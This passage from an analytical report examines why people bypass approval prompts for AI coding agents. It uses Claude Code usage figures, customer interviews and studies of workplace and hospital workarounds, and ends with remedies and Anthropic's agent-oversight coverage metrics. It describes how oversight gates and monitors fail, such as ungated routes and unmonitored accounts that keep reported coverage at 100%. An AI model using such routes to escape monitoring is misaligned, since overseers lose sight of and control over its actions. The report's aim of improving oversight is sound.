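Suppose she would bear 1% of the loss, perhaps through a smaller bonus, and counts a later loss at half its value. The gate is then worth $340 × 1% × 0.5 = $1.70 to her. If she bears the gate's whole $20 cost, she has a reason to skip it, even though it saves the retailer 17 times as much. She would have to bear about 12% of the loss before the gate was worth $20 to her.

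Longer waits and more reading both raise w. At Anthropic, even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents write, according to Wilmers and colleagues. A deadline can raise w suddenly. A 15-minute wait matters little on a quiet morning, but half an hour before a release it may delay the release to another day.

She also has to guess p and c, probably from what she has seen. If one action in 1,000 is harmful and she catches 13.6% of those, as Anthropic's paid testers did, she will catch one in about 7,350 prompts. At 50 prompts a day, that is about one every seven months, and on all the other days the gate seems to her only to cause delay.

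If she bears no personal liability, s is zero and any wait is too long. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer interviews that Anthropic published, describes the opposite case. Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at the payroll company Gusto, uses auto mode for most of his work but checks every tool call by hand when the agent touches production systems. "Ultimately, you're still responsible for what happens," he told Vorwerck. For that work, L and s are both large, and he puts up with the wait.

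### From unread approvals to ungated routes

People can get around an approval gate without switching it off. The mildest way is to approve requests without reading them. A more serious step is to grant standing permission for particular actions, and then to set broad rules that cover nearly everything the agent might do. Some people turn the prompts off altogether, and others move the work to a tool or account that has no gate.

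| Practice | What still gets a real review | What the company's log shows |
|---|---|---|
| Approving unread | Perhaps a request that looks very odd | A person's yes to every action |
| Standing permission | Everything except the permitted action | One yes, then actions allowed by a rule |
| Broad rule | The few actions outside the rule | Mostly actions allowed by a rule |
| No prompts | Nothing | Actions with no decisions |
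| Ungated route | Nothing | Possibly no entry at all |

A standing permission is a bypass when someone grants it to make the prompts stop, without judging the actions it covers. A rule that allows refunds of up to $20 to the original card isn't a bypass if the retailer has decided that those refunds are safe.

The log is most misleading when people approve requests without reading them, because those approvals look the same in it as careful ones. A route that requires no approval is the most dangerous, because the retailer may not know that an action happened and so can't investigate or undo it in time.

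### How often Claude Code users bypass prompts

In June 2026, when Claude Code still asked for approval by default, 49.5% of its active command-line users had written a standing rule for shell commands, the typed instructions that can do almost anything on a computer, according to figures published by Anthropic. About 5% of users had a rule allowing any shell command. Another 43% had rules allowing any program in a language such as Python, which in practice permits about as much. Roughly 97% of those who had written a rule had therefore written a broad one, and the share of users with broad rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

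A quarter of interactive sessions began with approval prompts off. At some point, 62% of users had worked without prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. The 62% figure is the weakest evidence of bypass because it includes even users who clicked only once, for a harmless command.

Suppose people with and without broad rules ran the same number of sessions on average. If both groups were equally likely to start with the prompts off, the prompts still applied to most shell commands in roughly 39% of sessions (75% × 52%). If only people with broad rules turned the prompts off, the share was 52%. In either case, the 97% approval rate describes only the requests that still reached a person.

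Auto mode suspends the broad rules because they would otherwise let commands skip the automatic check. The rules apply again when the user leaves auto mode.

#### What happened at Gusto

Anthropic reports that permission fatigue was pushing Gusto's engineers towards bypassing checks entirely, and that Gusto adopted auto mode to stop this. Vorwerck's interviews support part of this account. Martin Emde, who works on Gusto's AI tools, had seen the prompts slow his team down, and Kunsman wanted the speed of working without prompts but not the risk. Neither Anthropic nor Vorwerck says how many engineers had turned the prompts off, and Anthropic chose which customers to feature.

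About 10% of Gusto's session records since mid-May contain at least one refusal by the automatic check. Anthropic takes this as evidence that the check is useful, but the share could be this high even if most of the refusals were mistakes. In Anthropic's March test, the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless tool calls. At that rate, a session with 25 harmless calls has a 1 − 0.996²⁵ = 9.5% chance of at least one wrong refusal. Kunsman did find the refusals he saw sensible.

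### Do experienced users supervise in another way?

Some people who stop approving actions may be supervising the agent in other ways. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) followed Claude Code users as they gained experience, when manual approval was still the default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and this rose to more than 40% by 750 sessions.

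Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. People with around ten sessions stopped it in 5% of turns, where a turn is the work between a user's message and the agent's next stop. More experienced users stopped it in about 9%. Anthropic concludes that people switch from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

The Decoder interprets the same numbers less favorably, reporting that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". The interruption rate nearly doubles with experience, but experienced users still let 91% of turns run without interruption.

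People most often interrupted agents to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), or because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). None of the common reasons Anthropic lists is specifically about preventing harm, although some of the corrections may have prevented some. A person who interrupts to say "use the other library" is paying attention, but might still miss a dangerous command.

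The experienced users may have been different from the start. The study covers people who joined after September 19, 2025, and Anthropic published it five months later, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. Anthropic also acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input anyway.

Even someone watching carefully has to notice a problem before the action finishes. That can work for an hour of code edits, which the developer can inspect and reverse, but not for a payment that takes a second. Anthropic classed only 0.8% of nearly a million sampled tool calls from its business customers as irreversible, so monitoring may be enough for most actions. But 0.8% is still about 8,000 actions that an interruption might have come too late to stop.

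Anthropic argues from these results that regulators shouldn't require a person to approve every action, since this would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The study supports the claim about friction better than the claim about safety, because it didn't measure how much harm occurred under either method. Some of the people who turn prompts off are probably supervising well. For the retailer, a useful sign of good supervision is whether anyone was there to interrupt the agent. One engineer at the self-driving company Nuro told Vorwerck that an agent he started at 10 p.m. worked until 5 a.m. Auto mode was checking that agent's actions, but if he had turned the prompts off without it, nothing would have checked them.

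### What offices, hospitals and software teams found

Office workers bypassed security rules long before they had AI agents. In *The Compliance Budget*, Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008) interviewed 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or didn't follow the rules. The decision depended largely on the drawbacks and benefits each employee expected personally, as the inequality would suggest. Beautement and colleagues also argue that people comply only up to a threshold, as if each had a limited budget of effort for security.

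When people will put only limited effort into approvals, pointless requests use up effort that important ones need. Suppose the coding agent asks a developer for approval 120 times a day, and each request takes 15 seconds to read. Reading them all would take 30 minutes. If she will spend only 20, she reads 80 requests and approves the other 40 without reading them. If 12 of the 120 matter and they arrive evenly through the day, she reads 8 of those 12. If the retailer removes 60 harmless requests, the rest take 15 minutes and she can read all 12.

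There were only a few interviews, and they can't show where a person's threshold lies. *Comply or die is dead*, which used a larger set of interviews with 126 employees, also found that people's reasons for breaking the rules came from a conflict between security and productive work.

#### Shadow security

The most detailed account of what people do instead comes from Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse (2014), in *Learning from “Shadow Security”*. They analyzed 118 interviews, each about 50 minutes long, with employees of one multinational company. All 118 understood that the information they handled was sensitive, and 108 said they took active steps to protect it. Many broke the rules anyway:

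- 53 had found security measures blocking their main task, and 43 had responded with practices the company hadn't approved.
- 47 described security that slowed their work down.
- 38 had made their own arrangements because IT support was slow, and 13 mentioned people using a colleague's account while they waited for access.

A new member of one team got access to the systems about four months after joining, when he was about to leave. Under the inequality, almost any gate would fail if it imposed a four-month wait.

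Employees often replaced the official rule with one of their own, a practice Kirlappos and colleagues call shadow security. One employee described their rule as "not policy, my own best practice". Line managers often allowed this because they also put productivity first. A retailer that asks its team leaders to report bypasses may therefore receive very few reports.

People followed rules that took almost no extra effort. Nineteen participants mentioned security measures that fitted into other routines, such as clearing shared desks at the end of the day, which everyone had to do anyway.

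The participants volunteered in response to a company newsletter, so they may have cared more about security than their colleagues did. The interviewers also didn't press them to admit breaking rules. Both would make the counts too low. The study covered one company with no AI agents, so the counts are better evidence of why people bypass a gate than of how often they do.

#### Bar codes at the bedside

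Many hospitals have nurses scan the bar codes on a patient's wristband and medicine so that a computer can confirm that they match. Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues (2008), in *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*, studied how staff got around these checks. The researchers watched and interviewed staff, attended meetings and analyzed override records, and identified 15 types of workaround with 31 types of cause. Nurses overrode the system's alerts for 4.2% of patients and 10.3% of medications.

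Unreadable or missing bar codes, failing batteries and unreliable wireless connections were among the causes of workarounds in a study whose records covered nearly 308,000 doses, according to Today's Hospitalist's *Study finds big gaps in barcode safety*. Other workarounds arose because the scanning steps didn't fit the order in which nurses worked. A US government health agency titled its summary of the research *Hospital processes are the usual causes for workarounds*.

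A nurse stands next to the patient who would be harmed, so the harm doesn't fall on a distant stranger. Raising s would do little when the bar code won't scan and the patient needs the medicine. The same applies when an agent's approval gate fails to load or sends requests to a manager who has left the company.

Patient Safety Solutions' *Barcoding Better Not So Fast* (2021) describes a nurse who found a smudged label and copied a clean one from the ordering system. The computer would have confirmed the label but not the medicine. The article also cites a newer observational study that found problems with bar-code checks were still widespread. Outpatient Surgery's *Ideas That Work* (2024) notes that the patient-safety group ECRI listed these workarounds among its top ten concerns for 2024, sixteen years after Koppel and colleagues described them.

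#### Change approval in software

DORA, a research program that surveys software professionals, reported on change approvals in its 2019 *State of DevOps* report. Organizations that required an outside board or a senior manager to approve significant software changes were 2.6 times as likely to be low performers. DORA found no evidence that this approval was associated with fewer failed changes.

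The 2.6 figure partly reflects how DORA defines performance. The definition includes the speed and frequency of software releases, and waiting for a board reduces both. Companies may also add a board after a run of failures, which would make boards look worse than they are. The finding on failed changes is more useful to the retailer, because its board exists to prevent failures. It suggests that reviewers far from the work catch little, which would give developers good reason to resent the wait. But DORA's survey covers people's changes to software, not dangerous commands from agents, and it doesn't count how often teams evaded their boards.

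### When a lighter gate stops more harm

If people bypass a demanding gate, a less demanding one can protect the retailer better:

harm stopped = catch rate × share of harmful actions that go through the gate

The figures below are invented, apart from the 13.6%.

| Gate | Catch rate | Share of harmful actions that go through it | Harm stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 60% | 40% | 24% |
| Lighter | 40% | 90% | 36% |
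| Strict and impossible to switch off, reviewers stay careful | 60% | 100% | 60% |
| Strict and impossible to switch off, reviewers stop reading | 13.6% | 100% | 13.6% |

The strict gate is more accurate on each request, but it stops a third less harm than the lighter gate because people use it less than half the time. It would stop as much harm as the lighter gate if people used it 60% of the time.

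The table assumes that people bypass the gate equally often for harmful and harmless actions. If they keep it on for risky work, as Kunsman does, a strict gate in use 40% of the time might check 80% of the harmful actions and stop 48% of the harm. If they skip it under deadline pressure, when mistakes are more likely, it might check only 20% of the harmful actions and stop 12% of the harm. The retailer needs to know which actions bypass the gate as well as how many.

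For clearly dangerous commands, teams may not have to choose between strict and light approval. If Claude Code's old prompts covered 39–52% of sessions and people caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands they saw, manual approval stopped only about 5–7% of all dangerous commands. Auto mode interrupts people less and caught 89% in Anthropic's test. The trade-off remains for actions that only the user can judge, such as issuing a refund that a particular customer may or may not have been promised.

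### Remedies and their costs

#### Gates that users can't switch off

One remedy is to remove the option to switch approvals off. Companies can set Claude Code's default mode for everyone, as the healthcare company Garner Health did for all 550 of its employees, but a default only decides how a session starts. Enforcement is stronger when the check holds the credentials, so that the agent can't act without going through it.

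Enforcement can raise use to nearly 100%, but it doesn't make people read the requests they approve. In the table, a compulsory strict gate beats the lighter one only if its catch rate stays above 36%. An automatic check can meet this condition more easily than a person, because people get tired. Compulsory human approval makes sense for a few requests a day, but it could be worse than a voluntary gate if there are hundreds.

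Forcing people to use an approval gate causes other problems too. If the gate breaks down, all the work that needs approval stops. Kirlappos and colleagues warn that rigid technical controls can prevent shadow security but leave staff resentful and more resistant to the next rule. Punishing people who bypass the gate is also difficult, because finding every breach is expensive and there may be too many offenders to discipline. If the retailer's developers behaved like Claude Code's users, 62% of them would have broken a ban on working without prompts or clicking "don't ask again".

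#### Narrower gates

Another remedy is to ask people less often. Before auto mode existed, Kai Zhou, an engineer at Nuro, built a prototype that sent each pending action to a small AI model. The model approved the 90% of actions that were routine and passed anything sensitive to a person. Nuro's engineers hated answering prompts, but its security and legal staff thought turning them off was too dangerous. Asking only about sensitive actions gave each side most of what it wanted.

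Such a filter would cut the developer's 120 requests a day to 12. The model will sometimes misclassify a harmful action as routine, but a less tired reviewer may catch enough of the harmful actions that remain to make up for it.

Zhou and Evan Magnussen, a manager at Garner Health, both kept a person in charge of messages to other people. Zhou reviews what the agent writes about colleagues' code before it goes out, and Magnussen set auto mode not to approve emails or Slack messages. This rule is easy to state and covers many actions that can't be undone.

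A company can also have people approve a whole plan instead of each step. Anthropic says in *Trustworthy agents* that users tend to want to exercise judgment at this level. But people who approve a plan don't see the details of individual steps.

A company can also use a sandbox to limit what the agent can reach, so that fewer actions need approval. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) describes this approach. But in its article on building auto mode, Anthropic calls sandboxes safe but "high-maintenance", because someone has to configure each new capability. If nobody does, developers have a new reason to work outside the sandbox.

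#### An official emergency route

People sometimes have a good reason to skip the gate, as nurses do when a scanner fails. If the company gives them no official way to do this, they will do it secretly. An official process could let a named person override the gate for one action after writing down the reason. The permission would expire within an hour, and a colleague would review the case the next day.

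Claude Code has something similar for actions that its check is designed never to approve, such as sending secrets outside the company. Anyone who needs to do this must leave auto mode or run the command themselves. This at least makes it a deliberate human decision, although Anthropic doesn't describe any later review.

Reviewing ten overrides a week at 15 minutes each would take the retailer two and a half hours. The larger risk is that staff will start using the emergency route routinely because it is faster. If they use it for one request in three, those requests probably aren't all emergencies, and the retailer should find out why the ordinary gate is so slow. It should also keep the emergency route closed for actions such as permanently deleting the customer table, because a review the next day would come too late.

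#### Published bypass rates

A company can't fix an approval gate if it doesn't know people are bypassing it. Kirlappos and colleagues recommend measuring the effect of security rules after introducing them, because a lack of complaints doesn't mean people comply. They also point out that widespread rule-breaking makes real attacks harder to spot.

The retailer could publish the share of actions that ran without review for each team and type of action, along with the reason: a standing rule, prompts turned off or an emergency override. A high share for one team would suggest that the approval step doesn't fit its work. Magnussen says records of what agents do, together with fairly standard workflows, give Garner Health much more confidence in letting employees build on them.

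The bypass rate takes little work to measure if the software already keeps a log, but it's easy to distort. If managers punish teams for a high rate, people can lower it by leaving the prompts on and approving everything unread, or by moving to an ungated route that the log doesn't cover. The retailer should use the rate to repair gates rather than to rank teams, and should publish it beside the share of deliberately planted errors that reviewers catch. A detailed public breakdown could show attackers which gates people ignore, so the full version should probably stay inside the company.

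### Do Anthropic's oversight metrics measure coverage?

In September 2026, Anthropic proposed something close to a published bypass rate for AI companies. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a measure of how well the company can oversee and stop its own agents. Anthropic described its methods so that other developers could report the same figures, according to Wheatley (2026) in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*.

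The metrics measure coverage (the share of agents' actions that pass through a monitor), how long reviews take and how often a case is escalated. *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary, gives the results for August 2026. Coverage was 100%, the system blocked 0.002% of actions, or one in 50,000, and people reviewed about 50 cases a week. Anthropic's most-used internal platform alone had about 30,000 agents active at once.

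So 100% coverage doesn't mean that people approved the actions, or even saw them. With 50 human reviews a week, a monitor must handle practically everything alone. That could still be good oversight, since automatic checks caught far more than people did in Anthropic's test. But working out how much harm a gate stops requires its catch rate as well as its coverage. Park's list of what outsiders would still need includes the monitor's detection rate for known misbehavior and independent attempts to defeat the monitor.

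A coverage figure also depends on what the company counts. If an employee's agent acts through an unmonitored account, the action can be missing from both the monitored actions and the total, so the figure stays at 100%. An outside evaluator would have to look for such actions separately, for instance by comparing the monitor's log with the records of the systems the agents act on. Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several organizations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams, which should make this comparison possible.
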